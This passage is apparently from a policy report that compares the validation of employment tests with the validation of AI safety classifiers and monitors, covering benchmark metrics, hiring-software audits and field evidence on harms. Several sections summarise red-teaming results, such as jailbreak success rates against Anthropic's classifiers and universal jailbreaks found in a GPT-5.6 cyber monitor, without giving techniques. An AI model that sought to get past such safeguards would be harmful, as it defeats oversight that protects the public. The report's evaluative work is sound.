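Validity generalization is the idea that a test's validity often carries over to new workplaces. Psychologists once believed that every workplace had to validate a test afresh, because studies of the same test kept giving different results. Schmidt and Hunter argued in 1977 that much of this variation was chance. For example, if a test's true correlation with job performance is 0.20 everywhere and each employer studies 70 people, about 95% of employers will find a correlation between −0.03 and 0.43. Some will therefore conclude that the test is useless and others that it is excellent.

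How well a test predicts job performance varies more between settings for some methods than for others. The ranges in the table of estimates remain after researchers allow for chance, and the range for structured interviews is very wide. An employer that adopts a structured interview because the average is 0.42 could end up with 0.18. For a questionnaire on conscientiousness at work, Sackett and colleagues report an average of 0.25 with almost no variation between settings.

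The researchers suggest several reasons why results vary between studies. A label such as "structured interview" covers many products, and some employers design theirs carelessly. Assessment centers, for example, predict performance better when the assessors include both psychologists and managers. Studies also differ in how they measure performance and which jobs they cover. The researchers advise cautious employers to compare the low end of each range as well as the average, and to look for individual studies from similar workplaces.

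Safety classifiers probably vary at least as much, because platforms differ in their users, languages and policies. A harm study from one platform would be useful evidence for another, but the second platform's operator should have to show that the two platforms are similar, as the Guidelines require of an employer that relies on a study done elsewhere.

### Prediction across groups

A gap in average scores doesn't show whether a test predicts job performance equally well for each group. For decades, the prevailing view among employment psychologists was that cognitive tests predict equally well across groups or slightly overestimate Black employees' performance. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce questioned this view after simulating billions of samples. They found that small groups, unreliable scores and range restriction can hide real bias or make tests appear biased in favor of minorities.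 Raghavan and colleagues describe a growing consensus that tests often disadvantage minority candidates who would perform about as well as white ones, which is hard to reconcile with the older view.

Few employers could tell from their own data whether a test predicts performance equally well in two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a test correlates at 0.30 with performance in one group and 0.20 in another, a study needs about 1,400 employees from each. The comparison also depends on supervisors rating performance fairly. If they underrate a group as much as the test does, the test will appear unbiased.

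### Hiring software

Raghavan and colleagues surveyed 18 vendors' websites in 2019 and found that few mentioned validation. Good&Co, one of the better vendors, published fairly rigorous studies of its personality questionnaire but nothing comparable on the algorithm that recommended people for "culture fit". Vendors discussed bias more often, with 15 mentioning it at least in general terms and seven discussing adverse impact or legal compliance for their own products.

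Every vendor that made a concrete claim about removing bias focused on equal selection rates and the four-fifths rule. Several built a model, tested it for adverse impact, changed the model or its data if they found any, and tested it again. HireVue and pymetrics removed or gave less weight to information that correlated strongly with race or sex.

Raghavan and colleagues suggest a legal reason for this. Only adverse impact triggers the duty to validate, so a vendor that removes that impact spares its clients a validation study, and whether and how to validate becomes a business decision. The survey covers only what vendors had published at one moment, and some may have validated their tests privately. But it suggests that companies will try to improve whichever measure triggers a duty. If operators had to validate a classifier only when its flag rates differed between groups, they would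 have a similar reason to equalize those rates without reducing the number of cases the classifier misses.

More recent work gives little sign that vendors have become much more open. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) say in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that independent evidence for vendors' claims about reducing bias is still limited, and that employers often receive only high-level summaries of the software they use.

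Rhea and colleagues tested two products, Humantic AI and Crystal, that infer personality from a job seeker's writing. Both gave substantially different results for a person's résumé and LinkedIn profile, which the vendors treated as interchangeable. Crystal often gave the same résumé different scores when it was submitted as a PDF and as plain text. A test this inconsistent can't be valid, and the researchers showed this without job performance data. An auditor could check a safety classifier just as easily by changing a message's format and seeing whether the result changes.

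Bommasani and colleagues conducted the largest study of hiring software in use, with pymetrics' records for 3.4 million applicants, 1,746 positions and 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. For each job, at least 50 current employees chosen by the employer played pymetrics' games. Pymetrics then trained a model to distinguish these employees from random people in its database, and recommended applicants whose play resembled the employees'. The model therefore predicted resemblance to the chosen employees rather than job performance.

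Although pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from each model, about one in ten positions still had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for them at the same rate as the most successful group, they would have recommended about 11,500 more applications. These figures cover only the minority of applicants who reported their race.

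The study mainly examined what happens when many employers use one vendor. Among people who applied for ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, more than would happen if each decision were independent. An earlier experiment, which sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, found no such excess.

The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But under a realistic pattern of applications, a person needed to apply for 25 positions to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Safety classifiers could have the same problem, because if many platforms use one classifier, a threat that it misses on one platform will probably get past it on the others.

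Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance, so they could show who was rejected and how often, but not how many rejections were mistakes.

### What correlations can't show

A correlation between test scores and job performance doesn't prove that using the test improved hiring. The employer may have been choosing people just as well before, and the test may only repeat what an interview would have revealed. Tests of hiring software on old data have a similar limit. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of 40 works on AI recruitment, notes that a better score on a company's private records doesn't prove better hires. Those records also don't separate whether people were qualified, whether they were interested and whether the system showed them the job.

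The problem is worse for a safety classifier because blocking a dangerous answer may prevent the harm the classifier predicted, whereas a hiring test doesn't change how well anyone works. If the classifier works well, very few injuries could follow its highest scores, and a simple correlation would make it look useless.

An employer could get better evidence by introducing a test in some randomly chosen branches and comparing the performance of new hires there with that of new hires elsewhere. The Guidelines never required such a comparison. An operator could similarly roll out a new classifier or threshold to some users before others and compare the harm in each group.

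## Laboratory tests of safety classifiers and benchmarks

An employer that validates a hiring test has some record of how well people did the job. Developers of safety classifiers rarely know what happened after a message got through, so they test in other ways. They run the classifier on messages that people have already labeled, ask experts to try to get past it, and count how often it interrupts ordinary users. Labeled messages give estimates of the rates of misses and false alarms, but only for the kinds of cases in the set. Experts look for misses. Counts from ordinary traffic mostly give an upper limit on the rate of false alarms.

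### Agreement with labels

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a fairly typical test of Qwen3Guard, a family of free classifiers from the Chinese company Alibaba. The developers trained the classifiers on about 1.19 million examples, using votes from several of Alibaba's own language models to label any that were unlabeled. They then compared the classifiers' outputs with the labels in public datasets, including seven sets of English requests to chatbots.

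Qwen3Guard sorts messages into safe, controversial and unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial messages as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. On ToxicChat, a set of real requests to a chatbot, the largest version has an F1 score of 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. On another set, Aegis, strict mode does better, scoring 91.4% against 76.0% for loose mode. Neither mode matches both sets, evidently because the people who labeled them used different standards for what counts as unsafe.

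The developers report an average of 90.0%, calculated from the better mode's score on each dataset. In either mode alone, the average is about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% they report for the best competing classifier. An operator can reasonably pick the mode that suits its policy, but it has to pick before knowing which will score higher.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the labels. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger classifier matched the correct labels under every policy at once for only 46.3% of inputs. A score this low is possible even when a classifier is usually right on each policy. With five policies and independent errors, for example, a classifier that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right about 47% of the time. OpenAI also found that a dedicated classifier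 trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat one that reasons from a written policy.

F1 itself can rank a program that cannot tell safe from unsafe above one that can. In a July 2026 audit, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues tested up to 22 AI models on four benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. In one of the four, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether each is unsafe, which is much like a classifier's job. About 53% of the 571 records are unsafe, so a program that answered "unsafe" every time would get an F1 score of 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with usable results, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent.

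This happens because correctly passing a harmless case earns nothing directly:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

F1 therefore depends heavily on the share of cases in the set that are harmful. In the middle column below, the classifier has a miss rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and only the prevalence changes.

| Share of cases that are harmful | F1 of the classifier | F1 of always answering "harmful" |
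|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 0.1% | 0.016 | 0.002 |

A classifier's score on a balanced test set is a poor predictor of its score on live traffic. Developers still rely on such scores. *CHILLGuard* (2026), a paper on a Chinese-language classifier, uses F1 as its core metric, partly on datasets that its developers translated into Chinese. They correctly argue that accuracy can mislead when harmful cases are rare. If one message in a thousand is harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. Publishing the miss rate and the false-positive rate separately would avoid both problems.

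OpenAI publishes something close to a miss rate for the system that monitors GPT-5.6. It reports that the system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases, so it missed 5.2% and 19.4%. Subject experts and OpenAI employees checked the test cases, which included borderline or plausibly dangerous conversations from real traffic, cases from OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic cases meant to cover behavior that OpenAI had not seen in practice.

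These figures are not miss rates for live traffic. OpenAI made the set difficult on purpose, so the system may do better on ordinary attempts. But investigators can only contribute conversations that somebody noticed, and those nobody noticed may be harder. OpenAI lists the figures without the number of cases or a matching false-positive rate, so readers can't tell how precise they are or how many harmless conversations the system stops to achieve them.

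Some published scores can't be reproduced when someone else repeats the test. *DynaGuard* (2025) reran NVIDIA's NemoGuard classifier and got an F1 of 64.5% on a dataset where the published figure was 77.5%. Some of the classifier's outputs had left out the verdict on the chatbot's response. Scores for another classifier, ShieldGemma, had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points across repeated runs, depending on the dataset, while those for a third, GuardReasoner, varied by less than one point on the established datasets. Readers therefore need to know how much scores vary between runs to judge whether a three-point lead is noise.

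Public test sets may also overstate the accuracy of a classifier trained on similar data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the largest Qwen3Guard model classified 91% of 1,300 public prompts correctly but only 34% of 145 newly written ones. The new prompts may have been harder, but the 57-point gap is a good reason for auditors to write their own test prompts.

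### Expert testing and ordinary traffic

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-documented example of the other two methods. They screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples written from a list of rules about what is allowed.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the success rate of a set of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. To estimate the effect on ordinary users, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations and found that the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 conversations, so sampling error alone would allow a true figure from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. The classifiers also required 23.7% more computation.

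Anthropic reports that the second generation refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of ordinary traffic and required about 1% more computation. In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts to get past the system, experts found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works across many different requests.

This is strong evidence that the system is hard to beat, but Anthropic's calculated rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries is not a miss rate. Testers choose what to try, and someone who sends a hundred variations of a failed idea lowers the rate without learning much. The count also covers only testers whose queries the classifier refused more than 5% of the time (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026).

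The result also depends on how failure is defined. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports as its headline result that no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. An attack that succeeded on seven would not change that result. A reason for this demanding definition is that building a weapon takes many steps, and OpenAI likewise expects that an attacker would need repeated help. The test doesn't establish whether partial help is harmless.

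Other testers got very different results with another company's system. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it was told about, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. Unlike a real attacker, the institute's testers could see the monitor's reasoning and verdicts as they worked.

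The two results don't show that Anthropic's classifiers are better than OpenAI's, because the subject, the testers' access and the time they spent all differed. The same problem affects most comparisons between companies. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveyed 373 studies and found no single broad safety test that developers apply consistently. Companies differ in how many attempts they allow, who or what judges the outcome, and what they report.

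The 0.05% refusal rate in the traffic figures is a flag rate, not a measured false-positive rate, because nobody labeled every conversation in that month. The two rates are probably close, since nearly all users are harmless. But the refusal rate doesn't measure misses, and a classifier that was switched off would have a refusal rate of zero.

Traffic rates also depend on the threshold the operator chooses. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement, made when it launched Fable 5 with much broader classifiers, that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to a weaker model. Nearly 5% of sessions could therefore have involved a switch, a hundred times the earlier figure, although a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's classifiers covered more subjects. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an update had cut these switches for biology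 by about 85%. It said it had verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve good or bad ends), but it gave no miss rate from before or after the change. So large a cut in false alarms would normally bring some loss of detection, and outsiders can't tell whether this one did.

### Refusals and classifiers

A chatbot can refuse a dangerous request because it was trained to, or a separate classifier can block the answer. Many published safety scores measure only the chatbot's refusals, so they shouldn't count as evidence about a classifier.

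OpenAI reports results for GPT-5.6 and its monitor separately. In one test, the main version of the model gave a safe response to 94.3% of severe biology requests without the monitor. Suppose the monitor's 94.8% detection rate applied to the same requests. If the two safeguards failed independently, about 0.3% of severe requests would get a harmful answer past both. If the monitor failed only on requests where the model also failed, the figure would be 5.2%, about 17 times as high. OpenAI trains the two separately so that their failures will overlap less, but the published figures come from different test sets, so they can't show how well this works.

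Test results for gpt-oss-safeguard are especially easy to confuse because OpenAI tested it both as a classifier and as a chatbot. In a difficult set of conversations about instructions for self-harm, the larger model gave acceptable answers 83.1% of the time. That figure does not measure how many such conversations it would flag. OpenAI advises against using the model as a chatbot and ran the chatbot tests only because people who download it might do so anyway.

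Outside testers often measure a model and its filters together. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a test that mixes harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology questions. The best AI systems refuse more than 90% of the high-risk ones through a combination of the model's training and the filters around it. This combined figure is arguably what matters most to the public. If developers had a duty to validate the classifier, the filters' contribution would have to be measured separately, for instance by running the test with the filters on and then off.

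### What the benchmarks cover and measure

Most of the audits published in 2026 examine benchmarks for AI models, not classifiers. Their findings still matter for classifiers because these are tested with similar test sets and the same kinds of scores, and companies cite both benchmarks and classifiers as evidence of safety.

Safety benchmarks have narrow coverage. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 (81%) test only predefined risks with predefined triggers. Another 33 are designed to find new variations on known problems, and only two are designed to find unforeseen risks. About two-thirds of the benchmarks consist of isolated single exchanges, which are of little use for testing a classifier meant to notice a user growing more desperate over an hour. Only 34% include a statement of which risks they leave out.

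Yu and colleagues weighted pass rates by how common each kind of request is, but their figures for violence and sexual content both need correcting. Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of requests about violence and extremism, which made up 0.79% of real queries, so their formula gives about 1.5 unrefused queries per thousand. The paper reports a figure more than seven times as high. With the corrected numbers, sexual content rather than violence accounts for the most unrefused queries.

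Another problem is that one score may combine several abilities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard with four datasets that seem to measure whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of them, almost every model passes almost every item and the average pass rate is between 92% and 94%, so they can barely distinguish current models. Only HarmBench, with an average of 67%, still separates them.

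The researchers took 81 models' results on 398 HarmBench items, hid a fifth of the results, and tried to predict them. Three numbers for each model (one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted material) predicted the hidden results better than a single number, which should predict well if refusing harmful requests is one trait. The prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) was 0.258 with three numbers and 0.322 with the best single-number method.

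The copyright items, a quarter of the total, differed most clearly from the rest. Whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorized the lyric in training, which has little to do with whether it would help someone build a weapon. Even without these items, separate scores for direct and embedded requests predicted slightly better than a single score.

Stewart and colleagues also borrowed a method that psychologists use to find biased test questions, which looks for items on which equally able people from different groups get different results. They compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. The two companies' models differed on 13 items when matched on the overall score, but on only one when matched on the three separate scores. Using the overall score may have created most of the apparent differences, but the researchers do not rule out that the finer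 matching hid some real ones. Two AI judges scored all the answers, so any bias they share also affects the results.

Benchmarks with similar names often give conflicting results. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models that had taken three of their benchmarks. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how little of a harmful task an agent completes. But on R-Judge it recognized only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of any model. Both results can be correct because the tests measure different behavior, but a company could make the model look good or bad by choosing which one to report. A model can also look safe on AgentHarm because it isn't capable enough to finish the task.

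Small panels of models can also mislead. With seven models, the researchers found a correlation of −0.64 between the two tests, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. AgentHarm agreed fairly well with a separate jailbreak test, with a correlation of 0.72 after controlling for general knowledge, but some agreement was to be expected because both tests score compliance with harmful requests.

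Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this on a larger scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what each claimed to measure, dropped eight with saturated or unreliable results, and asked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly. Tests of reasoning and knowledge mostly did, but tests of refusal, bias and "safety detection" (recognizing unsafe content) often had near-zero or negative correlations.

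The safety detection group is closest to what a classifier does, and it includes Aegis, one of the datasets Alibaba used to test Qwen3Guard. The result suggests that a good score on one such dataset is weak evidence of a good score on another. But the models tested were general-purpose, so the result doesn't show that dedicated classifiers would rank as inconsistently.

Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two tests that were scored in the same way tended to rank models more similarly than two tests of the same concept. Whether an AI judge did the scoring made an especially large difference. A word like "refusal" may cover several legitimate things, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Either way, a regulator that required a good score on "a recognized safety benchmark" would let each company choose the one that suited it.

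### Which kinds of validity these tests support

OpenAI's biology tests come closest to showing content validity. OpenAI worked with outside experts to map the steps someone might take to acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, much as an employer analyzes a job before writing an exam. The public datasets provide weaker evidence of content validity because other people collected them for other policies.

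Even a careful sample may not be enough for some classifiers, because the Guidelines don't accept this kind of evidence for traits that nobody can observe. The evidence therefore suits a content classifier better than a misuse classifier, since instructions for making a toxin are visible in the text but a user's intention isn't.

The audits provide discouraging evidence, mainly about construct validity. HarmBench's single score doesn't measure a single underlying trait across the 81 models audited, and tests of safety detection agree too little with one another for any of them to serve as a standard for the rest.

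None of these developers gathered criterion evidence, which would have meant comparing the classifier's decisions with recorded injuries, thefts or attacks. They used labels in place of outcomes, roughly as employers use supervisors' ratings to validate hiring tests. But a supervisor has watched the person work, whereas someone who labels a message sees only the text and has to guess what it might lead to.

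Mislabeling harmless messages as harmful also distorts test results more as harm gets rarer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are truly harmful, and reviewers catch all of them but also mislabel 1% of the harmless ones. They will label 199 messages harmful, and 99 of those labels will be wrong. Judged against these labels, a perfect classifier would seem to miss about half of the harmful messages, and a classifier that copied the reviewers' mistakes would seem perfect.

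Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems, then estimated potential harm by weighting the failures by severity and by estimates of how many teenagers have such conversations. In scenarios about suicide attempts, they put the potential harm from GPT-5.6 at about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. Both models gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, and most of the difference comes from their assumed shares of users, 59% and 3%. These estimates are useful for deciding where to look first. However, the study tested chatbots' answers rather than a classifier, and the researchers say it doesn't estimate how many people were harmed.

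### The case for relying on laboratory tests

Developers can reasonably argue that, for rare and severe misuse, labeled cases and expert testing are the only evidence they can gather safely. A criterion study would need enough real attacks to compare with the classifier's decisions, and nobody should wait for those. A company also couldn't ethically switch off the classifier for a random group of users to see whether any of them built a weapon. Anthropic argues that misuse could be catastrophic, and OpenAI writes synthetic test cases because some of the behavior it fears hasn't appeared in its traffic.

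The Guidelines similarly allow an employer to forgo a criterion-related study when one isn't feasible, but the employer must still justify the test in some other way. It would be reasonable to expect the same here. The argument that a study isn't feasible applies well to biological weapons, but not to scams, harassment or self-harm, which are common enough that hospitals, banks and police already record many of the outcomes.

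It also doesn't explain why developers leave out figures they could safely collect. Anthropic could run its old and new biology classifiers on the same expert-written cases and publish both miss rates. The set would need to be fairly large, because a classifier that misses none of 590 cases could still have a true miss rate of about 0.5%. Some details could help attackers, which is partly why OpenAI keeps a fuller safeguards report private. But a regulator could read such a report in confidence, and publishing an overall miss rate with its sample size would give attackers little help in evading a classifier.

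Researchers can also test some of the steps that lead to harm without endangering anyone. OpenAI refers to earlier laboratory "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people carry out biological work. A similar study could have participants attempt a task with harmless materials, with the classifier switched on for some and off for others. The difference in their results would show how much practical help the classifier takes away. This would measure what people managed to do instead of what a reviewer thought of the text, though it still wouldn't show how much harm was prevented.

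## Field evidence on measured harm

How well an operator could match its classifier's decisions to recorded injuries or losses depends on the harm.

| Harm | What gets recorded | Who holds the data | Usual delay | How common it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | Disputed payments, money lost | Banks, payment companies, police | Days to months | A small share of payments, but many victims don't report it |
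| Self-harm | Hospital visits, deaths | Hospitals, coroners, health agencies | Days for hospital visits, months or more for causes of death | About 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thinking |
| Child sexual abuse material | Matches with known images, reports, identified victims | Platforms, child protection organizations, police | Almost none for known images, sometimes years for new ones | Unknown, because only detected material gets counted |
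| Hate and offline violence | Attacks and threats | Police, nonprofit organizations | Days to months | 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in Germany in about two years |
| Biological and cyber misuse | Outbreaks, security breaches | Health and security agencies, victims, insurers | Weeks to years | No base rate for AI-assisted biological attacks; breaches are common, but AI's part in them is rarely clear |

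### Payment fraud and child sexual abuse material

Payment fraud has the most usable criterion because each loss is a sum of money that left a known account on a known date, and banks can check their fraud models against these losses. Some losses are missing from the record because victims never notice them or are too embarrassed to complain, and some reports are false because customers dispute purchases they really made.

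The bigger difficulty for a safety classifier is that the bank has a record of the payment but not of the conversation. A scammer may write the messages with a chatbot, find the victim on a social network and collect the money through a third company. The three companies would have to match their records before anyone could tell which messages led to a loss.

Child sexual abuse material is itself evidence of a crime, and its circulation harms the child again, so a reviewer's label is much closer to measured harm than it is for an insult. Platforms compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known images, and US law requires them to report the apparent abuse material they find to a national clearinghouse. New images have no fingerprint, so nobody knows how many get through. Outside auditors can't easily find out, because possessing a test set would usually be illegal.

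Grooming, in which an adult prepares a child for abuse, is harder to recognize from text. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a message asking a 13-year-old not to tell her mother about a chat, which is alarming from an unknown adult but harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise. As far as they know, nobody has published a test set with pairs like this one for grooming, coercion or scams. A police investigation may eventually establish what a message was for, but few cases reach the police.

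### Self-harm: prediction and prevention

OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate measures signs in text rather than injuries, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend before she died. Validating a classifier on cases like this would require both the operator's chat logs and the death records held by hospitals and coroners.

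*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies that used medical records to predict these outcomes. The studies covered 35 million records. Depending on the outcome and the study design, the algorithms flagged 45% to 82% of the people who later died by suicide or needed hospital treatment for self-harm. They correctly classified 91% to 95% of the others as low risk.

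Spittal and colleagues also calculated how likely a flagged person would be to go on to be harmed in different populations. The table assumes an algorithm that is ten times as likely to flag someone who goes on to be harmed as someone who does not.

| Outcome within a year | Share of the population affected | Share of flagged people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
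| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

They conclude that these algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. An operator that only shows a helpline banner can tolerate many more false alarms than a hospital can. But a company that called the police over flags that were right one time in a thousand would probably do more harm than good.

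A classifier can also predict harm well but fail to reduce it. In 2017, the US Veterans Health Administration began using an algorithm to flag the 0.1% of patients at highest risk of suicide at each facility. In earlier work, patients in that tier had died by suicide at 30 times the overall rate, which is strong criterion-related evidence by the Guidelines' standards. When the algorithm flags a patient, clinicians review their care and try to contact them.

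McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, studied 173,313 veterans before and after the program began. They used patients just below the program's cutoff to adjust for other changes over time. The program was associated with fewer psychiatric admissions, fewer emergency visits and a 5% lower probability of a documented suicide attempt. The difference in suicide attempts was only 2% before they adjusted for age and sex, so its size is uncertain. They found no association between the program and deaths within six months.

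*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) covered a larger group over a longer period. After two years, the program was associated with an estimated suicide risk 0.92 times what it would otherwise have been. The 95% interval was 0.68 to 1.24, a range from about a third fewer suicides to about a quarter more. The study would have needed about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over one year.

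After years of national use, there is still no good evidence that the program saved lives, though these results don't prove that it failed to. One possible reason is that clinicians didn't reach every patient the algorithm flagged. By late 2018, they were reaching about 61%. A chatbot classifier that detects despair accurately could likewise fail to help if it triggers a banner that most people ignore. An operator should therefore validate the classifier and the response to its flags separately.

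### Hate and offline violence

Police and nonprofit organizations record hate crimes, but usually no one can trace an attack to a particular post, so the best studies compare places and periods. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) examined 3,335 anti-refugee incidents across 4,466 German municipalities over 111 weeks. The incidents ranged from property damage, by far the most common, to arson and assault. Two nonprofits compiled them from police reports, the news and government answers to parliamentary questions.

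In weeks when the Facebook page of the AfD, a German far-right party, had more posts about refugees, attacks on refugees rose more in places with more Facebook use. This link disappeared during major Facebook outages and where the local internet connection failed. Outages make a good natural experiment because server faults are unrelated to local tensions. But an outage blocks all of Facebook, so these results don't show what would happen if a classifier removed only the hateful posts.

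Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) provides evidence closer to that question. The law took effect in October 2017, and from January 2018 large social networks risked fines of up to €50 million for failing to remove hateful content promptly. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) compared municipalities where the AfD had many Facebook followers with those where it had few, before and after the law. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

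After the law, anti-refugee incidents fell by 1% for each standard deviation in AfD followers per person. The result held when the researchers controlled for election results, general Facebook use and internet access. The size of the effect is less certain because the 1% comes from transformed counts. Changes in these approximate percentage changes only when the counts are fairly large, and most municipalities had no incidents in most quarters. Compared with the average of the transformed counts, the drop is about 7.5%.

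In a second analysis, Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared Germany with a weighted combination of other countries, drawn from a pool of 21. They estimated that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year, including ones unrelated to refugees. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one, and attitudes toward refugees didn't improve, so they infer that the law made attacks harder to organize. However, they could establish the number of attackers in only 9% of incidents.

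This is good evidence that moderation can reduce violence, but it comes from evaluating a law, not a classifier. Toxic posts declined, but the researchers can't tell how much of the decline came from removals, from users holding back, or from hateful posts provoking fewer replies. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) also found less hate speech on German Twitter after the law, but it measured only what people posted.

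In its 2020 evaluation, the German government lacked the data to judge whether platforms were removing the right posts, according to the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter*. A moderation system can therefore reduce measured harm while its miss rate remains unknown, so a regulator that wanted to know both would have to measure them separately.

Evidence about missed content is mostly qualitative. Sabadin and colleagues cite an assessment commissioned by Facebook that concluded the company hadn't done enough before 2018 to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite Amnesty International's finding that Meta's systems failed to detect and respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. Neither case comes with a count of missed posts or an estimate of how many attacks better detection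 would have prevented.

Moderation also has drawbacks that crime figures don't measure. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, support moderation but warn that removing posts may distort debate, and they recommend clear, narrow rules based on existing law. Chatbot queries are even further removed from the potential criterion. About 0.14% of queries in the real conversations that Yu and colleagues used involved hate or toxicity, and no evidence links those queries to attacks.

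### Biological and cyber misuse

The closest thing to outcome data on biological misuse comes from controlled trials in which volunteers attempt harmless versions of the relevant work, some with AI and some without.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest published trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked on five tasks that together modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

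Only 4 of 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Across the tasks combined, success was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

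Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish, so the trial was too small and had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The models used are also well over a year old, and current ones are much stronger. Hong and colleagues advise against treating the result as an estimate of the worst-case risk.

Tests on a computer gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. One plausible reason is that knowing the answer doesn't give someone the manual skill to carry it out. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The studies also used different people, tasks and measures, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such estimates directly.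 It recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately.

Trials also vary greatly in size. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several, including a laboratory pilot with 10 participants. Developers sometimes conclude too much from small trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either Reflection's model or a competitor's. The company found no significant difference and concluded that neither model gave material help. But a small trial comparing two models can't establish that, because both may have helped equally.

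None of these trials tested a classifier. If a classifier cut the completion rate from 10% to 5%, researchers would need about 430 people with it and 430 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Each group would be more than five times as large as those Hong and colleagues had.

Cyberattacks are much more common, and victims can often estimate the damage in dollars. But they may discover a breach only months later, and they usually can't tell whether the attacker used an AI model. The AI company may have the conversation in which someone planned the attack, while the victim and its insurer have the record of the loss, and nobody can connect the two unless investigators identify the attacker's account.

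### Why operators see so few outcomes

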